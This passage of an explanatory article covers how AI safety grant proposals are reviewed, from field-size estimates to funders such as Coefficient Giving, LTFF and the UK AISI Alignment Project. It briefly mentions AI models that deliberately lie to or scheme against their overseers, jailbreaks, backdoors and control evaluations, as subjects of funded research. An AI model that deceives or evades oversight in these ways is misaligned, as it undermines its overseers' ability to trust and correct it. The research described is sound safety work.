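# Expert review of AI safety grant proposals in a small research field

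## What does an expert reviewer do, and how small is the field?

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. AI companies do some of this research with their own money. Philanthropic foundations and a few government bodies pay for much of the rest, and they choose what to fund largely by asking people who know the subject to read proposals. A reviewer is anyone whose judgement of a proposal helps the funder decide whether to pay for it.

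Expert review of AI safety grants descends from peer review in older sciences, but it has far fewer people to draw on. A national medical research agency can choose reviewers from a very large profession, while estimates of the size of the AI safety field range from several hundred people to a few thousand, depending on who counts and what they count. There is also much less evidence about how the review works. Peer review in other sciences has been studied extensively, but AI safety funders have published little about how their reviewers reach decisions, and most of what exists is funders describing their own process.

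### From first enquiry to decision

A hypothetical postdoctoral researcher wants eighteen months of funding to work on deception probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. She hopes to use those numbers to detect when the model is deliberately asserting something false. She finds a request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public call for applications on stated subjects. She responds with an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application with the idea, a rough budget and the names of the people involved.

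Someone on the funder's staff then screens the EOI, mostly for relevance, by asking whether the project, if it worked, would reduce the risk that the funder cares about. A probe that catches a chatbot's factual errors would interest a software company, but a funder worried about AI systems that deceive their overseers will ask whether the method also works on a model that has a reason to hide what it is doing. The screener can ask this without having built a probe, but needs some knowledge of the field to recognise a good answer in a few sentences. A good idea can easily be rejected at this stage if its author explains it badly.

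If the EOI passes, the researcher writes a full application with methods, milestones and a detailed budget. The funder then needs a reviewer who has worked on the problem, because general knowledge is a poor guide to technical soundness. An expert on probes would ask where the examples of deception come from. If the researcher produces them by instructing a model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. It would then do well in the researcher's tests but fail on a model that lies unprompted. The expert would also look for test data that differ in kind from the training data, and for a baseline, such as a second model that reads the transcript and guesses. An educated outsider might miss these problems and think the proposal is excellent.

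The same expert can say whether the plan is feasible. Probes need access to a model's internals, which a company's public interface normally does not give, so the researcher must either use a model whose weights anyone can download or have an arrangement with a developer. Someone who has run similar experiments will also know whether the computing budget is realistic. The expert can also say whether the team members have finished comparable work before and, if they are too junior to have a record, who can vouch for them.

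The decision usually falls to someone who has the reviews and a budget to divide. That person may fund the project, decline it, offer less money or ask for changes, and has to weigh judgements that can conflict. For example, a proposal may be technically flawless but have little to do with the risk, or it may address an important question without a workable method. Funders weigh these judgements differently, and their procedures also vary. Some skip the EOI, and in a small fund one person may screen the proposals, review them and make the decisions.

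### Panels and grantmakers

AI safety funders draw on two traditions of review. In academic science, proposals usually go to a panel. The funding agency publishes its criteria in advance, so applicants know how they will be judged. Reviewers score the same proposals separately, then usually meet to discuss their differences. The agency funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out, though some agencies give their staff more room than others to depart from the ranking. Several people have to agree before a proposal is funded, but the process is slow and takes many hours from busy people. Averaging the scores also tends to favour a proposal that everyone finds good over one that two reviewers love and a third thinks hopeless.

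In the other tradition, which comes from private philanthropy, an individual grantmaker takes the place of the panel. A grantmaker is someone whom a funder employs or appoints to investigate proposals and to recommend or decide grants. Grantmakers choose how to investigate, and may interview the applicant, call references, read the earlier papers or do none of these. When they lack the knowledge they need, they may turn to an external advisor, an expert outside the funder's staff whom the funder consults on particular proposals or on its priorities.

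A grantmaker can also change the proposal under review. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describe steering and reshaping applications while they investigate them. In 2026 they were putting more of their effort into identifying gaps in the field, recruiting founders and helping to set up projects to fill those gaps. A panel would have nothing to score in such a case, since the person who judges the idea has partly written it. This method suits a young field, where the best project may be one that nobody has proposed yet, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's judgement, which outsiders have little way of checking.

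Philanthropic funders tend to use grantmakers and government funders tend to use panels, but mixtures are common. Both use volunteer reviewers, who work part-time alongside a main job, unpaid or for a token sum. In AI safety, that main job may well be AI safety research, which qualifies volunteers to judge proposals but also gives them a stake in the result.

Reviewers in either system also have a view of which work matters. A research agenda is a programme of research built on a shared view of what the problem is and how to solve it. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, looked for these agendas in the projects that four training fellowships offer to junior researchers, reasoning that each project reflects what its senior mentor is pursuing. Garg calls the projects "more like a bet than a menu", and the description fits a grant proposal equally well.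 Two reviewers could agree on every technical detail of the deception probe and still disagree about its importance. One who has committed to reading models' internals will probably see it as central, while one who expects capable models to defeat such methods may see it as competent work but a distraction.

The differences are even wider at the edge of the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) contrast safety researchers, who tend to trace failures to a badly specified objective, with AI ethics researchers, who trace them to the social institutions that build and deploy a system. If a funder asks one reviewer from each group whether a proposal is relevant, the two are likely to interpret the question differently.

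### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one) were working on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He got the technical figure by adding up a table of organisations, which came to 604 FTEs at 67 active groups after he removed a duplicate entry. The curve he fitted to technical FTEs rises by 21% a year.

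To build the table, he searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He used this material to make "an intuitive guess" at the number of people. At the large companies, he counted only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

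Readers soon found errors, mostly undercounts. One thought that DeepMind's safety team had passed 40 people. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group to which McAleese had assigned 10 FTEs, put its technical staff at about 18 and pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to any organisation that uses the label. McAleese accepted that he had counted only the staff of AI safety organisations. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. But McAleese had changed his method and now gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. That change alone would inflate the past figures, which weakens the inference. Some entries were too high as well. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence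 in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use, extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 FTEs, technical and non-technical together, to ask whether the field needed more than its fifty or so grantmakers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, replied that even 1,400 was probably too low. The grantmaker argued that McAleese had missed staff at AI companies and academics whose work bears on safety, and that his growth model was unreliable. The grantmaker offered no better number, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers at the time, so a larger estimate helped its case for hiring. But other evidence supports both criticisms.

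In March 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted safety staff at four AI companies for the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026; also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Its count for Anthropic was 119, about three times McAleese's figure, partly because it included people working on security or users' mental health, temporary fellows and even people who report bugs for a reward. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low, and declined to supply their own.

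For academia, Roytburg and Miller used a keyword list and a language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then sorted the authors. They found 9,634 people whose papers in the sample were purely about safety, of whom only 1,233 had published more than one. Another 2,328 authors with at least two papers had published on both safety and ethics. These figures do not convert into FTEs, since a student who helped with one paper counts as much as a professor. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which would hide some researchers, and defined safety broadly enough to include general work on robustness. Academic safety research is growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that it rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over six years.

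Judging by these counts, well over a thousand people probably now do serious technical safety research, and McAleese's 600 is probably a minimum. For a funder assessing a proposal, the total matters less than the number of people who know the specific problem it addresses. McAleese gave each organisation a single category, so adding up his entries gives only a rough size for each area. Interpretability has about 120 FTEs at ten active groups. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has 11 FTEs at two groups. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are, has 8 at three. Even if the last two areas were three times as large, each would have only a few dozen people, and not all of them would be senior enough to review.

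### When everyone knows the applicant

The people who have trained deception probes themselves, and so could judge this one, might include the applicant's doctoral supervisor, the leader of a company team that is about to publish a competing method, a former employer who would like to rehire her, and someone who plans to apply to the same funder next year and doesn't want to make an enemy. If the funder excludes all of them, it gets a reviewer who has fewer conflicts of interest but knows less about probes.

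In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network of authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher were with another safety specialist. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, so a funder looking for an informed reader outside the safety circle has few people to ask. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the part of the field with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they described close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and warned of a drift towards a single way of thinking.

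One person can also hold several positions at once. According to his public forum profile, Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. As a regrantor for the funding platform Manifund, he also recommends grants from a budget it assigns to him. He sits on the boards of two other organisations and advises five more. These roles are not evidence of partiality, but when a former MATS trainee looks for funding, the grantmaker who knows their work best may be the one who ran their training. An institution can also have two roles, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does. This government body funds outside research and is the largest employer in McAleese's technical table, at 50 FTEs.

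Funders face four difficulties. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and reviewing takes time from research and mentoring that the field also needs. Reviewers disagree, sometimes about the methods and sometimes about whether the agenda behind a proposal is worth pursuing. Because few people read any one proposal, one confident opinion can decide the outcome. Reviewers also have ties to the people they judge, which may bias their views or make them reluctant to state them. Easing one of these difficulties tends to worsen another. Adding a second and third reader would reduce the first one's influence, but the funder has to find them in the same small group. Strict recusal rules, which require reviewers with a conflict of interest to withdraw, may remove the only person who could have spotted a flaw in a proposal's training data.

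## Who reviews proposals for philanthropic funders?

The philanthropic funders that disclose the most about how they review proposals rely on individual grantmakers. Some of these grantmakers have left research to do the job full-time, and others do it alongside a main job, often in AI safety. Most public information about them comes from announcements, job advertisements and answers on internet forums. These sources describe the reviewers well and the stages of an application fairly well, but funders seldom publish a reviewer's opinion of a particular proposal.

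### The technical team at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving employs its own reviewers. In September 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants, according to a colleague's comment in the forum discussion *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). By November 2025 the team had three grant investigators, as Jake Mendel (2025), one of its grantmakers, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025.

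Mendel says the team looks for people who could succeed in a research career. He was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and his colleague Max Nadeau had worked on robustness and interpretability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the team, lists both as program officers. The other two staff members it lists, a chief of staff and an operations associate, came from charity evaluation and consulting. Mendel doesn't expect to be an author on any papers in the foreseeable future, so he presumably now keeps up with the field mainly by reading other people's work and talking to them about it.

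In a team this small, one person's specialism can decide which subjects get serious attention. In a reply to Mendel's post, another grantmaker at the funder said they knew interpretability and theory much less well than he did, and so thought the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in those areas without him. Mendel writes that if outsiders wish the team were doing something, there is a good chance that the team lacks either the time to think about it or "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad".

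In the same discussion, a critic who had spoken to the funder three times went further, saying that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The critic added that the people who could explain those problems were usually asking for money at the time, which made open conversation difficult. The critic sent the team about ten names of possible grantmakers, but many of them would have preferred to stay in research and recommend grants on the side. This is one person's opinion, and people who favour an underfunded agenda have a reason to think that the funder doesn't understand it. But the criticism is consistent with what Mendel says about missing expertise.

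### Setting the terms of the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight that Open Philanthropy was especially keen to fund, including evaluations of AI control. It also marked three for which Open Philanthropy would set a high bar: new, more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people.

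Open Philanthropy said that it had drawn up the list "in consultation with our technical advisors". It did not name the advisors in the call or explain how their advice led to the stars and daggers. It said the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators already knew, and warned readers not to treat it as a ranking of objective importance. According to the MATS advertisement, a fellow may write a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, which usually means a long literature review and "gathering takes from lots of external people". The 2025 advisors may likewise have given opinions that the staff then weighed, but Open Philanthropy hasn't said so.

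The staff also did a good deal of reviewing before anyone applied, by deciding which projects would be eligible. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, sets out criteria for each one. Projects on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, had to look for cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Inputs that merely confuse the model did not qualify, because the staff expected such failures to become rarer as models improved. A researcher who disagreed with that prediction could have written an excellent proposal that the reviewers would have had to reject.

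Other criteria dealt with experimental design. Applicants who wanted to study backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, had to assume an attacker with unrestricted access to the model's weights. Proposals that assumed a weaker attacker would be a low priority or out of scope. A control evaluation needed one team to design safeguards, another to try to defeat them, and realistic tasks that gave a malicious model the opportunity to do harm. A screener can check most of these points quickly, and two screeners are more likely to agree about them than about whether an idea is promising.

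Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro (2025) also posted the guide on a research forum, as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*, and asked for comments on their priorities. One researcher welcomed the call but was sad that it put so little emphasis on how to build a system that does what its developer intended. This researcher wanted more work on amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge another system's output during training. A second researcher doubted that such work needed charitable funding, since AI companies would probably adopt the methods anyway if they improved products and ignore them otherwise. After a long exchange, the two researchers agreed that the call had left out some worthwhile research on debate, a method in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.

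Few applicants see their funder's priorities criticised in this much detail. But the criticism came after Open Philanthropy had opened the call, so it was probably more useful for a future list of priorities than for this one.

### From three hundred words to a decision

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer each one within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send research plans, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation, and told some others to revise and resubmit their EOI. For a small grant, the full proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main concerns further. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and hoped to move faster on some requests for computing and other research expenses. People who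 wanted to start a new organisation faced more checks and a higher standard.

The call does not specify who read which applications, or when staff would ask for an outside opinion. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* is a little more specific about a different team, which funds people and projects that build up the field. Depending on the case, that team's staff send written questions, arrange a call, consult advisors with relevant expertise, or do more than one of these, so an outside expert does not necessarily give an opinion on every application. The technical team may well work in a similar way, especially since its staff have more research experience.

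According to Nadeau, applications often fail because applicants don't read the eligibility criteria, don't show that they understand earlier work or don't explain how their project differs from it. Some also give no sign that anyone on the team has completed a machine learning project before, and Nadeau advised them to find a collaborator or mentor who has. These faults are quick to spot, and a reader who knows the literature can often tell from a paragraph whether the applicant knows it too.

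The postdoctoral researcher who wants to build deception probes could have applied under activation monitoring, which had neither a star nor a dagger. She could also have presented her probes as an application of white-box techniques (methods that use a model's internals), an area with a star. Open Philanthropy noted there that such methods had seldom beaten ones that use only a model's inputs and outputs, so her reviewer would closely examine the transcript-reading baseline. She would have 300 words to cover that, identify the closest earlier work, and show that her team can run the experiments.

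The call closed in April 2025, although staff kept accepting some late applications. Mendel now spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, suggesting projects to researchers or encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. In one case, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations with Gross and his collaborator Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave them $1 million to attempt a much larger project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They later founded a company, Theorem, and told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Theorem has since raised money at a high valuation, but that is better evidence of its commercial prospects than of its value for AI safety.

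More senior staff must approve a grantmaker's recommendation, even when the grantmaker has helped shape the project. They have less time to study the subject and often depend on the grantmaker's account of it.

The team is also bringing in less experienced people. According to MATS, its fellows work as junior grantmakers, who may help to lead investigations, process incoming proposals and interview outside experts. A fellow who is still learning the job may therefore be the first person to read a proposal. Candidates can show their technical knowledge through research papers, earlier mentorship programmes or work at a safety organisation, though this matters slightly less for generalists.

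### The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individual researchers, and for most of its history its reviewers had other jobs. In 2023 its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Linchuan Zhang was a senior researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Caleb Parikh led EA Funds, the group of charitable funds that included LTFF. In the discussion by Linch and colleagues, Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff.

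The managers were volunteers in 2020. Zhang also began as a volunteer, in 2022, but by September 2023 he was working for the fund almost full-time, at least temporarily. Guest managers served alongside the permanent managers for limited periods.

EA Funds generally recruited new managers through people who already knew the fund. *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) records that the chairs of the funds and their parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed on that year's appointments after consulting existing managers and external advisors. A commenter on *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, which covers a later round, thought the private appointments were sensible but asked whether guest managers could be recruited through public applications. Private appointment is quick, and existing managers are probably good judges of who understands the field,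 but new reviewers are then likely to come from the same circles as the old ones.

The chair assigned each application to one manager, who evaluated it. By 2023, the chair was usually the only other person to look at it. Habryka said managers had been so busy in the preceding months that they had hardly discussed grants with one another. If a proposal raised questions the manager couldn't answer, the fund could consult outside experts. Zhang mentioned "advice from experts on tricky grants" as one reason a chair would benefit from a good professional network.

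The fund described a borderline application in which a student mentored by a fairly well-known safety researcher asks for six to twelve months' support to explore an idea. The mentor is enthusiastic, but the managers and some of their advisors are not. Daniel Eth, who also answered questions for the fund, said the main benefit of funding such a person would be the chance that they turned out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. So the manager had to judge the applicant's potential as well as the project, often from little more than some related experience and signs of interest in the field.

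In the fund's earlier years, managers published their reasons for grants. The fund later stopped requiring this and listed its grants in a public database, leaving some out. Donors and applicants could still see who the managers were, but had much less chance to see a particular manager's reasoning.

When the fund was looking for a new chair in 2023, Zhang looked first for deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment. He thought that a funder needs people who can quickly understand new work across a wide range, even if they aren't the field's very best scientists. Otherwise, he said, mediocre scientists or people with no technical background would end up setting the research agenda without meaning to. He ruled himself out partly because he thought his technical understanding wasn't deep enough. He admitted that he hadn't studied the history of science funding, so this is a manager's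 opinion and not a finding, but it explains why the fund was reluctant to hand its decisions to generalists.

Bergal worked at both LTFF and Open Philanthropy, but she estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's better applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Parikh added that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped LTFF less than people might think, because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating good applications that LTFF couldn't afford to fund. If one busy LTFF manager misjudged an application, the applicant therefore couldn't count on a second review elsewhere.

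### Two views of full-time grantmaking

LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing, after its managers decided to step back. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) explains why the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. He believes full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work they fund. In his view, they rarely understand an area well enough to back a promising idea that others have overlooked or look down on, unless they already have many years of experience in it. He also thinks their earlier commitments make it harder for them to change direction.

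Parikh was explaining his own departure, and other managers may not share all his reasons. His account points to a weakness in the arrangement he defends, since he and his colleagues were leaving partly because they had other valuable work to do. People skilled enough at research or running organisations to be excellent part-time reviewers will always have other valuable work.

Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics could create legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was responsible for the fund. Over time, Parikh found himself choosing which grants to consider partly by what suited the Centre's operations, as well as by his own view of their merit. He thinks the Centre's choice was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working under it.

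EA Funds has replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin (2026), introduced it in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. He previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital and finance. He was hiring an associate with initiative and enough knowledge of the field to have independent views. Parikh advises the fund. It will mostly make grants of less than $150,000, and Lundin plans to publish quarterly reports explaining some of its decisions.

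Unlike Parikh, Lundin argues that a fund that reads thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes gets a better overview of the field and its people than most individuals can. He also expects full-time staff to reply faster and more reliably, and points to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success he attributes mainly to its leader going full-time. But reviewing animal welfare grants may require different knowledge from reviewing AI safety grants, and a good overview of AI safety doesn't make a reviewer a specialist in it.

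Nobody seems to have compared the grants made under these two arrangements. Parikh describes LTFF's track record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which would make a comparison difficult, because the arrangements differed in who the reviewers were as well as in the hours they worked. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, an assessment for donors, Giving What We Can says it is too early to tell how full-time leadership will affect the new fund, which it hopes to evaluate in early 2027.

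Some of LTFF's managers will continue to review part-time, for example through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). An undated version of ARM Fund's website lists its managers and its advisors, who include Sam Bowman, the head of an alignment research division at Anthropic. In ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the managers say that they disagree about the dangers of AI and when those dangers might arise, but that they all look for a good track record and a concrete account of how a project would reduce risk.

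The other route is Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Its evaluators rank projects by priority, and participating donors choose which evaluators to follow, using a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) developed for its own recommenders. Parikh expects the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The platform normally charges donors 2% for evaluation, which suggests that it pays its evaluators, but it waived the fee for LTFF's money.

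### Other private funders

The AI Safety Fund is unusual because AI companies provide part of its money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, and together they put in more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, took over.

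The Frontier Model Forum says in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process". The grants totaled more than $5 million and covered subjects as different as biological threats, cybersecurity and monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users. One person would probably not have the technical knowledge to judge all of these. The announcement does not name the reviewers or describe their expertise, so applicants can't tell from it whether the Forum found specialists for each subject or whether any reviewers worked for the Forum's member companies.

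Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs several funds, has its own staff review proposals. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of those funds, reports that Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026. That is twice as many as Coefficient Giving's technical team had in November 2025, though Longview's six also work on policy. Longview sends the reports of its private funds to the donors and does not publish them, which makes it hard for anyone else to assess the grantmakers' reasoning.

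Schmidt Sciences, one of the AI Safety Fund's backers, also makes its own grants. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026) invited researchers worldwide to apply for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. A grant at the upper end would be as large as the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants combined.

The table compares the funders whose arrangements are clearest, together with the AI Safety Fund, whose reviewers remain anonymous in its announcement.

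| Funder | Type of reviewer | Paid? | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety) | Full-time grantmakers with research experience; junior fellows; outside advisors | Staff are paid; the 2025 call is silent on advisors | Staff yes; advisors not in the 2025 call |
| LTFF (closing, 2026) | Mostly part-time managers with other main jobs; guest managers; outside experts on some grants | Volunteers in 2020; at least one employee by 2023 | Managers yes |
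| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff, with LTFF's former lead as advisor | Staff are paid; advisor's terms not stated | Yes |
| ARM Fund | Managers, some of them part-time; outside advisors | Not stated | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators whom donors choose to follow | Probably, from a 2% fee | Some, before the first round |
| AI Safety Fund | Not described in its grant announcement | Not stated | No |

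## Who reviews proposals for government funders?

Government funders tend to tell applicants more about the review process than philanthropic funders do, but less about the reviewers. A researcher applying to Coefficient Giving can look up the careers of the people likely to read her proposal, but can't be sure how they will weigh its strengths and weaknesses. When AISI opened its Alignment Project in July 2025, it published the criteria, the stages and the planned date of each decision, but not the names of the reviewers.

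The Alignment Project funds research on AI alignment and control, usually through grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI leads it, with money and computing from a coalition of other governments, charities and companies. It launched with about £15 million and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

### How the Alignment Project chose

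AISI described its process in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and answered applicants' questions in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The process began with an EOI, as Open Philanthropy's call had earlier that year, but AISI's EOI was longer. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant papers or other research outputs.

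Staff first checked whether each applicant was eligible. Experts whom AISI calls Research Sponsors then judged the EOI on five criteria. The project had to be relevant to the programme's aims, feasible within its time and budget, and innovative, which meant more than a small improvement on existing work. It also had to be actionable, with tangible results and a plan for sharing them with people who could use them. The team needed the capacity to deliver, which sponsors judged from its track record and whether its budget was reasonable.

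An application had to pass all five criteria. This is stricter than adding up scores, because a brilliant idea can't make up for a team with no record. AISI warned people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. But when asked which criterion counted most at the EOI stage, AISI replied that it evaluated EOIs "holistically". Sponsors could have done both, by rejecting anything that clearly failed one criterion and then comparing the rest as a whole. AISI didn't give applicants pass marks or weights, so applicants couldn't tell how much weakness on one criterion a sponsor would tolerate.

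The postdoctoral researcher with the deception probes would probably have passed easily on relevance. She might have found it harder to show innovation, since a sponsor who knew the earlier probes would ask what hers added. She could have led the application if her university employed her for the length of the project. A PhD student without an employment contract could only have been a collaborator.

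AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a sponsor, who helped turn the EOI into a full proposal. The guidance allowed four weeks for this, though AISI told applicants that three was typical. The sponsor could help narrow the research question, criticise the method, point out risks and check the budget. The sponsor would also read the whole application before the applicant submitted it.

A separate panel then reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept sponsors out of the judging to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal may want it to succeed, or may recognise their own ideas in it and judge them kindly. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, a grantmaker who has helped to design a project can recommend it to more senior staff. AISI's rule guards against this bias, but it also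 excludes the expert who knows the proposal best. The guidance doesn't cover whether a sponsor could tell the panel about any remaining doubts.

If the project won a grant, the sponsor returned to follow its progress, typically through monthly calls. Sponsors had no vote on the full proposals, but they worked on successful projects from the first draft to the final report.

### What the partners and advisors could influence

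Each funder in the coalition could also review and score applications by its own criteria. AISI hasn't published these extra criteria alongside its own five, so it's hard to know how much they mattered. They could have mattered a good deal, because the partners had their own programmes to consider. In the UK government's press release for the launch, for example, a technical specialist at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, said ARIA was particularly excited about mathematically rigorous work that would complement its own AI safety programme.

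The Canadian research organisation CIFAR chose only projects led by researchers in Canada, so an equally good proposal from another country would have needed a different funder. The four projects it supported drew on game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

OpenAI joined later and contributed £5.6 million. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is OpenAI's own account, but it fits the timing, since the company announced its grant when the first round was nearly over.

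AISI names seven expert advisors on the Alignment Project's website. They include Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer; Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; and Marcelo Mattar, a professor of psychology and neural science. Their job is to guide the programme's "direction and research focus", and AISI doesn't list them as reviewers. Some have ties to the programme's funders or grantees. Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, a funder, as Transformer noted in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. The people who scored the proposals remain anonymous, so outsiders can't check them for similar ties.

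### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The table shows the results alongside the timetable AISI published in advance.

| Step | Who judged | Planned dates, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOI | Research Sponsors, after an eligibility check | 10 to 17 September | 101 shortlisted from over 800 |
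| Revision | Nobody; a sponsor advised each applicant | Until 15 October | Full proposals |
| Full review | Separate panel, then selection board | Decisions 5 to 19 November | 60 funded |

About one application in eight reached the second stage, and about three in five of the shortlisted proposals then won a grant. So the first stage eliminated around 700 applications and the second only 41. Some of the 700 were presumably ineligible, but sponsors must have rejected most of the others, and the independent panel never saw them. AISI's protection against advocacy bias therefore applied to the stage where far fewer applications failed, and people reading short EOIs decided most of the outcomes.

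Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so a researcher whose EOI failed couldn't tell whether a sponsor had found a real flaw, misunderstood the method or preferred other projects. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the moment sponsors began reading, but its guidance doesn't define a conflict or specify how many sponsors would read each EOI.

The planned week for Stage 1 was very short for this number of applications. Reading 800 EOIs once, at half an hour each, would take 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people. A second reading would double that. Applications opened on 30 July, so sponsors might have started on early submissions, but researchers often apply close to a deadline. AISI had planned a longer shortlisting period, two to four weeks according to its *Grants* page, for its smaller Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000.

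AISI hasn't reported how long Stage 1 of the Alignment Project took, but the dates for the whole round suggest that something took longer than planned. AISI had aimed to give applicants a decision by 19 November 2025, but the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Reviewing may not account for all of those three months. AISI could have told the winners privately well before the announcement, which coincided with the last day of an international AI summit in India. New partners had also joined, which may have required further agreements.

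The late contributions probably changed the result as well. The fund grew from about £15 million to £27 million, and AISI later stated that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round, or roughly £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so a proposal in the middle of the shortlist may owe its grant as much to the added money as to its reviewers. According to the UK government, the projects were in eight countries, while applicants came from 42.

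In February 2026, AISI promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. It later said on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. AISI had told unsuccessful first-round applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again, so the change leaves several hundred people with neither an explanation of their rejection nor a second chance at the same fund. AISI also has only one round of results from which to judge whether its two-stage process works.

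### A panel at the NSF, a director at ARIA

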